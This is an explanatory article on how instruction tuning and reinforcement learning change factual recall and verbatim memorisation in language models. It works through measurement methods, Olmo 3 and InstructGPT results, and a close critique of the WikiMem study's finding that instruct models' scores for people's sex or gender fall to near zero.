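# How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning affect factual recall and memorisation in language models

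## Training stages and measures of what a model knows

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. The result is a base model, which continues text. In post-training, the same network learns to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer and solve problems with checkable results. The result is the instruct model, the released version that most people use in chat.

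Pretraining stores many facts in a model's weights, along with some passages word for word. The evidence on how post-training affects them conflicts. Some experiments find more recall afterwards, some find less, and others find that the facts remain but the model no longer states them in reply to an ordinary question. These effects influence how far people can trust a chatbot's statements and whether personal data or copyrighted text from the training set can appear in its output.

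### From predicting text to answering questions

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient model to follow because the institute released its data and checkpoints for every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected code, mathematics and question-answering data, then 50 or 100 billion tokens that extend the length of text the model can handle. The standard objective for such training, in the notation of *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), is to maximise

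$$J(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Nothing in the sum marks a sentence as true. A fact enters the weights because it makes some later word easier to predict, and a much-copied paragraph enters the same way.

A base model has no particular tendency to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, gives an example: given "What is the capital of France?", the model may produce another question, about the capital of Germany. This is a good prediction because lists of quiz questions are common on the web.

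Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on prompts with finished answers, raising the probability of each token of the given answer. Ettinger and colleagues used 2,152,112 prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, including real user chats, mathematics problems and tool-use sessions. Other models wrote many of the answers. If an answer contains a fact that the base model lacks, the loss still pushes the model towards stating it.

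Training phases overlap more than their names suggest. Olmo 3's midtraining mix includes instruction data and reasoning traces, so its base model has already trained on this kind of data before SFT begins. The Instruct version also starts from a checkpoint that had gone through SFT on long reasoning traces. Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore measures the difference between two released models, and the amount of instruction data used to train the base model varies between model families.

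### Preference training

The next stage trains the model using comparisons between answers. Its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI applied to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and began with SFT on some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to give the preferred answer in any pair a higher score. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable.

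Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the objective of that last step in its usual form:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $D$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. Training is "on-policy", meaning that the current $\pi_\theta$ generates the answer $y$. The reward model's score for that answer is $r_\phi(x,y)$.

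The second term is the KL penalty. It compares the current model with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers the current model gives. The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the current model moves probability onto answers that the SFT model rarely gave. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and because without it the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

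This objective rewards accuracy only to the extent that the people ranking the answers prefer accurate ones. A ranker who cannot check a date may well prefer the more fluent of two answers, and the reward model will learn that preference too.

The objective has an exact solution, which is useful for thinking about facts:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

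The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability in the SFT model by an exponential of the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to one. An answer that started with almost no probability remains improbable unless its reward is enormous, while answers that already had substantial probability can easily change rank. Real training only approximates this optimum, and an update on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts.

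Direct preference training reaches for the same optimum without a reward model. The most common version, DPO, takes a fixed set of prompts, each with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$. Write $s(y)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$ above its value in the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. DPO then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

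where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens relative to the starting model. It can even fall while both answers become less probable, provided the worse one loses more. Olmo 3 Instruct went through DPO with 259,922 prompts. For many of them the better answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse one from a model with 0.6 billion, so neither was on-policy.

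RLHF and DPO also differ in which text the model trains on. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that, in the reinforcement step of RLHF, the language model is given only the prompts from the dataset and learns from scores on its own completions. DPO and related methods such as IPO, which Pappu and colleagues tested, raise or lower the probability of the text in the preference data itself, which gives the model a more direct way to memorise that data.

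### Rewards from a checker

Olmo 3's last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples an answer, a program checks it, and the model is trained to maximise the expected reward, often with an algorithm called GRPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. They rewarded code for passing tests and instruction-following answers for satisfying every stated constraint. Chat answers cannot be checked this way, so another language model graded them between 0 and 1. The full mix contained 171,950 prompts.

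Ettinger and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which the RLHF objective uses to keep the model close to its starting point. They describe omitting it as common practice and say that this permits freer updates without destabilising the run. Many recent training recipes therefore lack this constraint.

Scores on PopQA, a benchmark of short questions about both famous and obscure entities, changed at each of these stages. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 23.7% after SFT, 28.5% after DPO and 25.0% after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 16.5%, 20.7% and 14.1% at the same stages, so its score fell by 6.6 points during reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. Accuracy alone does not show whether the smaller model lost the facts or still held them and gave them less often.

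### Recall, reproduction and ranking

A language model's "memory" covers several abilities. One is factual recall, which means giving a correct fact from the weights alone, without documents or search, however the question is worded. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this strictly in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links two entities, such as the band Oasis and the Boardwalk club, where it played its first gig. The researchers asked a model four questions about each fact, two wordings in each direction, and counted the fact as known only if more than half of the model's gradable answers to each question were correct.

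The study also tested whether a fact is in the weights. The model was given the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears, and had to either complete the sentence or answer a question that replaced the last sentence. A model that succeeded at either task was counted as having "encoded" the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since encoding needs one success out of two and recall needs four out of four. Still, the results show that a model can complete the passage where it encountered a fact and miss a question about it. The study compares models of different sizes and generations, not a base model with its tuned version, so it does not show how much of the gap post-training causes.

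Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word, or nearly so. The usual test is to give the model the first part of a passage and check whether it writes the second. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call a passage that passes this test "discoverably extractable"; in one of their examples, each part is 50 tokens long. To include near-copies, Pappu and colleagues allowed an edit distance of up to a tenth of the length. They also used a control model that had never seen the passage, to exclude matches that a model could produce by guessing.

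Extractability is how readily a model reproduces memorised material under a given prompting method, and any reported measurement must specify that method. A tester who has the training data can prompt the model with the exact opening of a passage, but an outsider has to find a prompt that works. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "extractable" only for the outsider's case.

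A third ability is assigning a true statement a higher probability than several false variants of it. The tester computes these probabilities, so the model does not have to generate any text. A model may pass this test and still fail to produce the fact when asked an open question, because an open question allows wrong answers that were not among the tester's variants.

### Greedy answers, samples and log-likelihood

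Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Washington state. Its most probable answer is "Seattle", with a probability of 0.30, and it gives the correct answer, "Olympia", a probability of 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and each name is treated as one token for simplicity.) Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the model answers "Seattle" and is marked wrong under greedy accuracy.

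If the model instead answers 32 times, sampling at random according to its probabilities, each sample misses "Olympia" with probability 0.95. The probability that at least one sample contains it is $1-0.95^{32}$, or about 0.81. Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. At $k=32$, the model usually passes this question, which it gets wrong under greedy decoding.

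Ranking by negative log-likelihood uses the probabilities directly. The negative log-likelihood of an answer is minus the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so more probable answers have lower scores. "Seattle" scores 1.20 and "Olympia" 3.00. Each additional token adds to the score, so testers often divide it by the number of tokens to avoid penalising longer answers.

"Olympia" may then be a latent fact, one that the model can produce under some conditions but does not give as its usual answer. Such facts seem to be common. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first for only 17.2% of questions drawn from the database DBpedia, but had it among its top five candidates for 57.9%. Memorised text behaves similarly. Hayes and colleagues describe a passage that the model Pythia 12B reproduced with greedy decoding for 36 tokens,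 after which the correct token ranked second and the output diverged from the passage. Random sampling recovered the whole passage with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts. Their formula for $n$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^n$, gave the 0.81 above.

A model can also get a high pass@k by guessing. A model that knew only the names of twenty towns in Washington, and picked among them evenly, would also give "Olympia" a probability of 0.05 and pass at $k=32$ about 81% of the time. Guessing can raise top-five scores in the same way. A latent fact differs from a guess in that the model gives the right answer a higher probability than comparable wrong ones, such as Spokane and Tacoma. The experiment on personal facts in the next section uses a calibrated score for this reason.

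Suppose next that developers train the model further and pass@32 on this question falls. Several quite different changes produce that result.

| State of the model | P(Olympia) | P(Seattle) | Greedy output | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.05 | 0.30 | Seattle | 0.81 |
| Lower probability | 0.01 | 0.40 | Seattle | 0.28 |
| Abstention in 80% of replies | 0.01 | 0.06 | "I don't know" | 0.28 |
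| Mismatched prompt format | 0.01 | 0.06 | another question | 0.28 |
| Erasure | 0.0001 | 0.30 | Seattle | below 0.01 |

Three of the rows have the same pass@32. In the abstention row, the model declines four times out of five, but it still answers "Olympia" once for every six times it answers "Seattle". Its accuracy on the replies that attempt an answer is still 5%. Calderon and colleagues leave unattempted answers out of their accuracy figure for each question, so abstaining more would not lower a model's score on their measure, but the score would drop sharply on a benchmark that counts every non-answer as an error. Training can produce such habits. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT tends to hedge on simple questions.

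A mismatched prompt gives the same numbers for a different reason, which is that the base model continues the quiz instead of answering it. Post-trained models can also be mismatched with a prompt. Calderon and colleagues note that such a model may continue an unfinished sentence plausibly without stating the fact, so they added a version with a question. Using one prompt for both models therefore risks measuring the effect of the prompt instead of what the models know. Testers can check for this by changing the format, for instance by showing a base model a few solved examples first and giving an instruct model the chat layout it was trained on.

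When the probability is lower, the ratio of "Olympia" to "Seattle" has actually changed, from 1:6 to 1:40. This change need not be permanent. By the formula for the RLHF optimum, a reward advantage of $\beta\ln 6$, about $1.8\beta$, would have made "Olympia" as likely as "Seattle" before the fall. After it, the advantage needed is $\beta\ln 40$, about $3.7\beta$.

Erasure is the hardest of these to establish, because the only evidence for it is that every test tried so far has failed to find the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that a scoring method using the model's internal states ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any method based on its outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. In extreme cases, the internal method ranked the right answer perfectly even though the model almost never produced it across large numbers of samples. A fact's absence from a model's samples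 is therefore weak evidence that it has been erased.

### Two early expectations

The InstructGPT paper was the first widely cited report of damage from post-training. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, and they called this loss of capability in exchange for better behaviour an "alignment tax". The four benchmarks they named were SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a scene; and translation from French to English. None of these tests whether the model can recall facts without being given a text.

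To remedy this, they mixed ordinary next-token training on pretraining data into the reinforcement step. Scores recovered on all four benchmarks, and the model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still scored lower on the others. Increasing the KL penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores. These results suggested that further training can overwrite things the model could do before, and that continuing to train on the old data protects them.

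Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The same LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples did worse than LIMA. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, tuning should change how a model answers far more than what it knows. Zhou and colleagues inferred the claim about knowledge from how little data the tuning needed, since the judges compared only the overall quality of responses.

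Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes the superficial alignment hypothesis as an influential view and recasts it as the question of whether post-training changes what a model represents or only how it turns those representations into answers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the original statement never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and that critics have exploited this imprecision. If tuning lowers the probability of "Olympia" from 0.05 to 0.01, the hypothesis as worded does not settle whether the model has lost knowledge or changed how it answers.

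## Facts about 200 people in base and instruction-tuned models

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) scored the same statements of facts about 200 people in a base model and in its instruct version, without asking either to write an answer. Instruction tuning raised the measured memorisation of every kind of fact in the test except sex or gender, for which it fell to near zero.

The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models is a side result, reported in one bar chart and a few sentences of a paper about data protection. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased, but a developer cannot act on such a request without knowing which facts about the person a model holds. Staufer designed the test to identify those facts.

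### The WikiMem test

Staufer's dataset, WikiMem, draws on Wikidata, a collaboratively edited database that stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value (such as Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris). WikiMem covers 243 properties, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. Each property has a plain template sentence and ten paraphrases. One language model wrote 50 rewrites of each template, another ranked them for closeness in meaning and variety of wording, and Staufer kept the top ten.

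The experiment used only the five most frequent properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Staufer sampled 100 people with a high web presence and 100 with a low one, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and number of language editions. The models, which ranged from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, received each fact in all 11 phrasings. For each phrasing, Staufer compared the true value with 100 false ones taken from other people's entries, such as "nurse" or "carpenter" for an occupation.

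Staufer computes the probability the model assigns to each version of the sentence and counts a phrasing as successful if a version with a true value ranks first. Because the model doesn't generate any text, its score can't be lowered by declining to answer.

Staufer also tried opening the prompt with up to four other facts about the person. Earlier work had found that this helps extraction, but here it lowered every model's scores. Staufer guesses that the added context spreads probability over more plausible endings.

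### The calibrated score

Ranking by raw probability would favour common values. "Teacher" is a likelier end to a sentence about almost anyone than "biologist", whatever the model knows about the person. Staufer corrects for this with the score

$$s(h,v)=\big[N(h_0,v)-N(h,v)\big]-\alpha\;\underset{\tilde h}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[N(h_0,v)-N(\tilde h,v)\big]$$

where $N(h,v)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the sentence that gives person $h$ the value $v$. The generic subject $h_0$ is a phrase such as "This person", so the first bracket measures how much naming the person raises the log-probability of the value. The second bracket measures the same thing for $\tilde h$, a set of similar-looking names. For Jane Doe these include "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". Subtracting their average effect is meant to remove whatever the model infers from the sound or cultural origin of a name.

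Suppose Jane Doe is a biologist. The numbers below are invented, and they count only the tokens of the occupation.

| Candidate | $N$, "This person" | $N$, "Jane Doe" | $N$, similar names | Effect of her name | Effect of similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| biologist (true) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| teacher | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| nurse | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

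"Teacher" has the lowest negative log-likelihood after Jane Doe's name, so it is the most probable of the three. But "biologist" ranks first on the calibrated score, so the phrasing counts as a success. Memorisation in Staufer's sense can therefore include latent facts.

Staufer sets $\alpha$ to 1, and at that value the generic subject drops out of the formula. The two $N(h_0,v)$ terms cancel, which leaves

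$$s(h,v)=\underset{\tilde h}{\mathrm{mean}}\,N(\tilde h,v)-N(h,v)$$

For "biologist" this is 5.5 − 3.5 = 2.0, as in the table, so the real name makes the value $e^{2.0} \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the scrambled names typically do. The correction depends on the probabilities the model gives for the scrambled names. "Jane Eod" still contains "Jane", so a model that gives "female" a very high probability for Jane Doe may give it nearly the same probability for Jane Eod, and "female" would then score close to zero.

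### Memorisation rate and strength

Memorisation strength measures how decisively the true value wins. Each candidate has a margin, its score minus the best score among the others. In the example the margins are 1.8 for "biologist", −1.8 for "teacher" and −1.9 for "nurse". Strength is the winner's margin expressed in standard deviations above the mean margin:

$$z^*=\frac{\Delta^*-\mu}{\sigma}$$

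That gives about 1.4 here. With the full list of candidates the models averaged between 2.3 and 3.8.

The memorisation rate summarises how often a true value ranks first. Where a person has several occupations or languages, any of them will do. The main table in *What Should LLMs Forget?* gives results for nine models:

| Model | Rate, well-known | Rate, lesser-known | Strength, well-known | Strength, lesser-known | People with nothing memorised (well-known / lesser-known) |
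|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 10.2% | 4.4% | 2.73 | 2.51 | 6 / 31 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26.3% | 11.7% | 3.09 | 2.92 | 0 / 7 |
| Pythia 12B | 24.2% | 9.5% | 3.11 | 2.97 | 0 / 17 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.1% | 11.7% | 3.09 | 3.03 | 0 / 12 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 37.4% | 18.3% | 3.72 | 3.07 | 0 / 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3.38 | 3.08 | 1 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.3% | 18.7% | 3.77 | 3.37 | 0 / 5 |
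| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 29.0% | 13.5% | 3.16 | 2.66 | 3 / 23 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 2.55 | 2.27 | 13 / 46 |

Every model did better on well-known people. Larger size helped only up to a point, as Llama 70B had a slightly lower rate than Llama 8B but a higher strength. Mistral Small differed from the other models. Staufer manually questioned its instruct version about five lesser-known people, giving it hints from their Wikipedia pages, but got only general answers. Staufer suspects the cause is filtered or deduplicated training data.

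Staufer describes the criterion behind these rates in two conflicting ways. The first is the percentage of phrasings that put a true value first, and the second requires all 11 phrasings to do so. A fact that succeeds in six of the 11 phrasings would contribute 55% under the first rule and nothing under the second. A follow-up study, *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), describes WikiMem's rule in a third way, as success in a majority of phrasings, under which the same fact would count in full.

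The table's figures suggest that the rates are percentages of phrasings. Pythia 410M memorised at least one property for 94 well-known people. With five properties per person, counting each fact as all or nothing would give a rate of at least 94 out of 500, or 18.8%, but the reported rate is 10.2%. Seven of the nine rates for lesser-known people are also below the minimum for all-or-nothing counting. Unless Staufer used a looser rule for counting people than for computing rates, the 38.8% for Llama 3.1 8B means that a typical fact about a well-known person succeeded in a little over four of the 11 phrasings.

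Under a lenient count, in which one successful phrasing is enough, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B and well-known people rises above 80%. Random guessing does not account for most of that, because a model picking evenly among 101 values would succeed at least once in 11 independent attempts only about 10% of the time. Staufer thinks the lenient count may be the legally relevant one, because European regulators ask whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means.

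### Base against instruct

The bar chart compares the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the five properties. The instruct version has the higher rate for occupation, birthplace, citizenship and language. For sex or gender, the base model's rate is low and the instruct model's is close to zero. Staufer reports the same pattern for all the models tested, and suggests that developers may have added safety constraints for sex or gender.

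The rise in the other four properties is evidence that post-training does not generally erase facts about people. The prompt format is unlikely to explain the rise, because the test sentences are plain statements of the kind a base model continues, and a format mismatch would more likely have hurt the instruct model. A uniform sharpening of the model's preferences would not explain it alone either, because multiplying all differences in log-probability by the same factor would not change the order of one-token values.

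But a higher rate need not mean more facts. If the rate is a share of phrasings, it can rise because a model recognises the same fact in seven wordings instead of four. There seems to be plenty of room for this, since by the lenient count Llama 3.1 8B already linked most well-known people to the right value in at least one phrasing. Staufer also concedes that the test partly measures how well a model handles Wikidata's stiff wording, and that a false value may sometimes rank above the true one because it fits the grammar better. Instruction tuning on varied prompts could plausibly help with both. Staufer does not report a lenient count for each version, which would show whether tuning let the model recognise any facts it had previously missed in every phrasing.

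The gender figure is difficult to interpret for a different reason, because Wikidata does not have 100 different false values for this property. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) counted 5.2 million people with a recorded sex or gender, of whom 71.27% were labelled male, 28.71% female and 0.02% nonbinary or trans. A hundred random draws would usually contain only "male" and "female". Staufer removed duplicates by the person's name, not by value, and does not explain how the ranking treated repeated values. If it simply compared the two labels, a model choosing at random would be right about half the time, so ignorance alone cannot explain a rate near zero. The base model's low rate is odd for the same reason, so the test may handle this property badly in both versions.

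Even the clearer part of the result is thinly reported. The abstract mentions 15 models, but the main table lists nine. The other six are presumably instruct versions, but there are no rates for them apart from the Llama chart, so readers cannot tell how large the gain was in the other families. The chart's caption also does not specify whether the chart covers the well-known group, the lesser-known group or both.

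Staufer ran all the models with weights quantised to 4 bits, which saves memory by storing each weight as one of 16 levels. Checks against 16-bit and full precision showed negligible differences, while 1-bit and 2-bit versions did much worse. This suggests that 4-bit quantisation had little effect on the overall rates, but Staufer does not break the check down by property or by base and instruct version.

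The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because Staufer wanted to assess them together and tested no checkpoint between the base model and the finished instruct version. Either stage could have produced the gain, or one could have raised the rates and the other lowered them by a smaller amount. The same uncertainty applies to the fall in the rate for gender.

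### Later audits of named people

Staufer and Morehouse adapted the method to commercial chatbots, which do not let outsiders score a sentence of their choice. They shortened the value to its first two characters, as in "Harry Potter's residence is Ho", and told the model to output the corrected last word. For each property, they used up to five phrasings and added 20 random two-character openings as alternatives to the true one. They tested eight models on 50 properties, for 100 famous people and 100 invented names.

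Sex or gender was among the five most precise properties for five of the eight models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok-3, Cohere's Command A and Llama 3.1 8B). The Llama result contrasts sharply with WikiMem, but the study lists Llama without the "Instruct" label that the other two open models carry, so it may not be the version whose gender score collapsed. The task also contains a hint, because the prompts always include the opening letters of the true answer, while under the study's sampling scheme they would include those of the opposite label only about one time in 12. Calibration against a generic person should remove some of that advantage.

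In the same study, 303 residents of the European Union tried the test on their own names with GPT-4o. It gave the right sex or gender in 94.4% of cases and the right date of birth in 4.4%. Few of these people can have appeared much in the training data, and first names indicate gender far more often than date of birth. Accuracy across all properties was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who did not.

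Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* that a correct output alone cannot show whether the model memorised a record, inferred the trait from context or fell back on what is common in the population. They put the odds of guessing a full date of birth at less than one in 35,000, so a correct date is good evidence of memorisation, whereas a correct gender is very little evidence.

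A model may also leave out an attribute that it would give if asked. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, analysed 100 million statements collected from GPT-4.1. The collection procedure prompts the model for facts about one subject, then repeats the request for every new name in the reply. The statements describe about 1.2 million people but mention gender for only about 22% of them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 mentions gender mainly when it is relevant to why someone is notable. WikiMem's fall is a different kind of result, because its test sentences already mention gender.

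None of these three studies compares a base model with its instruct version, so they neither confirm nor contradict the gains in the Llama chart. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) compared the two and found that the base model did better on a task that includes questions about where people died.

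## Why a tuned model may stop stating gender and other sensitive attributes

Staufer suggests in one sentence of *What Should LLMs Forget?* that safety constraints are why the instruct models' WikiMem score for sex or gender fell almost to zero, but none of the paper's experiments test this.

Safety training may have taught the models to refuse questions about a person's gender, or made them less likely to name any protected attribute (such as gender, race or religion) in any kind of text. The cause may also be unrelated to safety training. Models adapted to a chat layout may handle statements outside that layout differently, or the score may work badly for an attribute with only two common values.

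The chat layout does not easily explain the result for gender, because Staufer tested all five attributes with the same kind of plain sentence and four of them improved. A format problem would have to affect sentences about gender but not sentences about citizenship.

### What a refusal would do to the score

WikiMem gives a model no opportunity to refuse, but refusal training could still make "female" less probable after "Jane Doe's gender is" by making endings such as "not something I can discuss" more probable. If it moved 99% of every gender label's probability to such endings, each label would become a hundred times less probable, and its negative log-likelihood would rise by ln 100, or about 4.6. Because the increase would be the same for every label, their ranking would not change.

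A general reluctance to name protected attributes would cancel out in the same way. The ranking changes only if training alters the odds between the labels. With two labels, and with the weight Staufer gives to the similar-name correction, the true label ranks first exactly when

$$L(h)>\underset{\tilde h}{\mathrm{mean}}\;L(\tilde h),\qquad L(h)=\log\frac{P(\text{true label}\mid h)}{P(\text{false label}\mid h)}$$

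where $h$ is the person's name and $\tilde h$ stands for the scrambled versions of it. (To get this, subtract the false label's score from the true label's and require the result to be positive.) The real name has to favour the true label more strongly than the scrambled names do on average.

Training could change these odds. If the training examples treated gender as unknown unless stated, a model might learn to give "male" and "female" equal probability after any name. Both sides of the inequality would then be close to zero, and small accidental differences would decide the ranking. The true label would rank higher about half the time, as it would by chance.

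That figure depends on how Staufer counted. Suppose a fact counts only when all 11 phrasings succeed, and the phrasings are independent. A model that guesses, with a 50% chance of success on each phrasing, would then pass about once in 2,000 attempts. A model that succeeds on 70% of phrasings would get a rate of 2%, and one that succeeds on 80% would get only 9%. A modest weakening of the association could therefore take the rate from low to almost nothing. But if the rates are shares of phrasings, as the main table suggests, the guessing model would score 50%.

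### How the measure could produce the fall

The score could also fall while a model becomes more certain of people's gender. This is an inference from the formula, and Staufer does not examine it for gender. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that the probabilities of "female" and "male" add up to 1.

| Model | P(female), Jane Doe | P(female), Jane Eod | P(female), Enaj Doe | $L$, real name | Mean $L$, scrambled names | Label ranked first |
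|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 1.20 | female |
| Instruct | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.48 | 3.54 | male |

The instruct model is more confident than the base model that Jane Doe is female, but it fails the test because it is equally confident about the scrambled names. The correction removes what a model infers from the name itself, which is often most of the signal for gender. A tuned model that infers gender more confidently from first names could therefore score lower.

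Still, this effect would also tend to move the rate towards 50%, because when the real and scrambled names give nearly equal odds, either can give the higher odds. A rate close to zero requires an effect that disfavours the true label almost every time.

Repeated values among the alternatives could give a score close to zero even to a model that knew everyone's gender perfectly. Wikidata's proportions imply that 100 alternatives drawn at random would include about 71 copies of "male" and 29 of "female". If the ranking kept the copies, the correct answer would tie with 71 identical sentences for a man and 29 for a woman. If rounding errors or sorting order then gave each tied sentence an equal chance of ranking first, the entry marked as true would come first 1.4% of the time for a man and 3.3% for a woman.

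Two details in *What Should LLMs Forget?* count against this. In the formulas, the candidates form a set, so identical labels would merge, and a false candidate is one outside the set of true values. According to a footnote, Staufer also treats a true and a false value as equal if their measured similarity in meaning exceeds 0.75, so "British English" can stand in for "English". Applied to gender, this rule would turn a tie with an identical copy into a success, but Staufer does not say whether the rule covered gender.

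Ties would explain why gender scored low in both versions, but not why it scored lower in the instruct version than in the base version, unless the base model's successes came from some other quirk of the ranking.

Citizenship and language offer a partial check on both artefacts. Names carry information about them too, and a random sample of people would include many repeated countries and languages, yet tuning raised the scores for both. If the measure is at fault, it must distort the results mainly when nearly all the alternatives have one of two values. Staufer's data could test this, since people with a very common citizenship should then score worse than people with a rare one.

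The fall also appeared in every model family where Staufer compared the two versions. An artefact of the score would automatically appear across families. Safety constraints could explain the pattern only if several developers had made similar choices, which is possible but requires more coincidence or a shared norm.

### Gender in an audit without the name correction

Staufer and Morehouse adapted the score for their later audit. Their version keeps the comparison with a generic person and has no step for similar names. Gender ranked among the most precise attributes for five models, four of which are commercial models that have gone through post-training, so post-training does not generally prevent a model from producing gender.

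The same audit's results make a general rule against stating sensitive attributes seem unlikely. Sexual orientation was among the five attributes on which GPT-5 had the highest precision for famous people. GPT-4o was also at least 60% accurate on sexual orientation for ordinary residents of the European Union, although a model could do well there by always naming the most common orientation.

The models had to give only a corrected last word, which may have made refusals less likely. A model that refuses to discuss someone's gender in conversation might still complete "fe" as "female". Staufer and Morehouse also found that models often default to "male", which is correct for most people in Wikidata.

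Gender was in neither the top five nor the bottom five for the two small models labelled "Instruct", Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B. This is consistent with a moderate loss from tuning in small models, but hard to reconcile with a near-total loss.

### Separating the weights from the prompt format

Staufer's chart compares two sets of weights under one prompt format. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, varied both the weights and the prompt format, using the same Llama 3.1 8B model on a different task. They studied "synthetic respondents", which are models prompted to answer a survey as a member of some demographic group. Some researchers use them in place of people.

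The main experiment covered eight models and 15 waves of the American Trends Panel, a large US survey by the Pew Research Center. For each question, the model had to distribute 1,000 hypothetical people with a given profile, such as Black Republicans, across the possible answers. The real distribution for the same group came from the survey's records.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos then tested whether the model had used both parts of the profile. They measured its error, the difference between simulated and real answers, separately for Black respondents and for Republicans. If the model combined the two traits, its error for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of those errors. In 75–82% of cases, depending on the model, it resembled one of the two errors more closely than their sum. They treat the trait with that error as the one the model kept.

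Keeping one trait might be reasonable if it were the one that mattered more. To check, they found which trait moved real people's answers further from the national average, and computed

$$\Delta=\text{share of pairs where the model kept the trait}-\text{share where it mattered more}$$

A negative $\Delta$ means the model dropped the trait too often. Across the five models with full coverage, $\Delta$ was −9.5 percentage points for race and −5.0 for religion, but +12.5 for gender, so these models gave gender more weight than real opinion justified.

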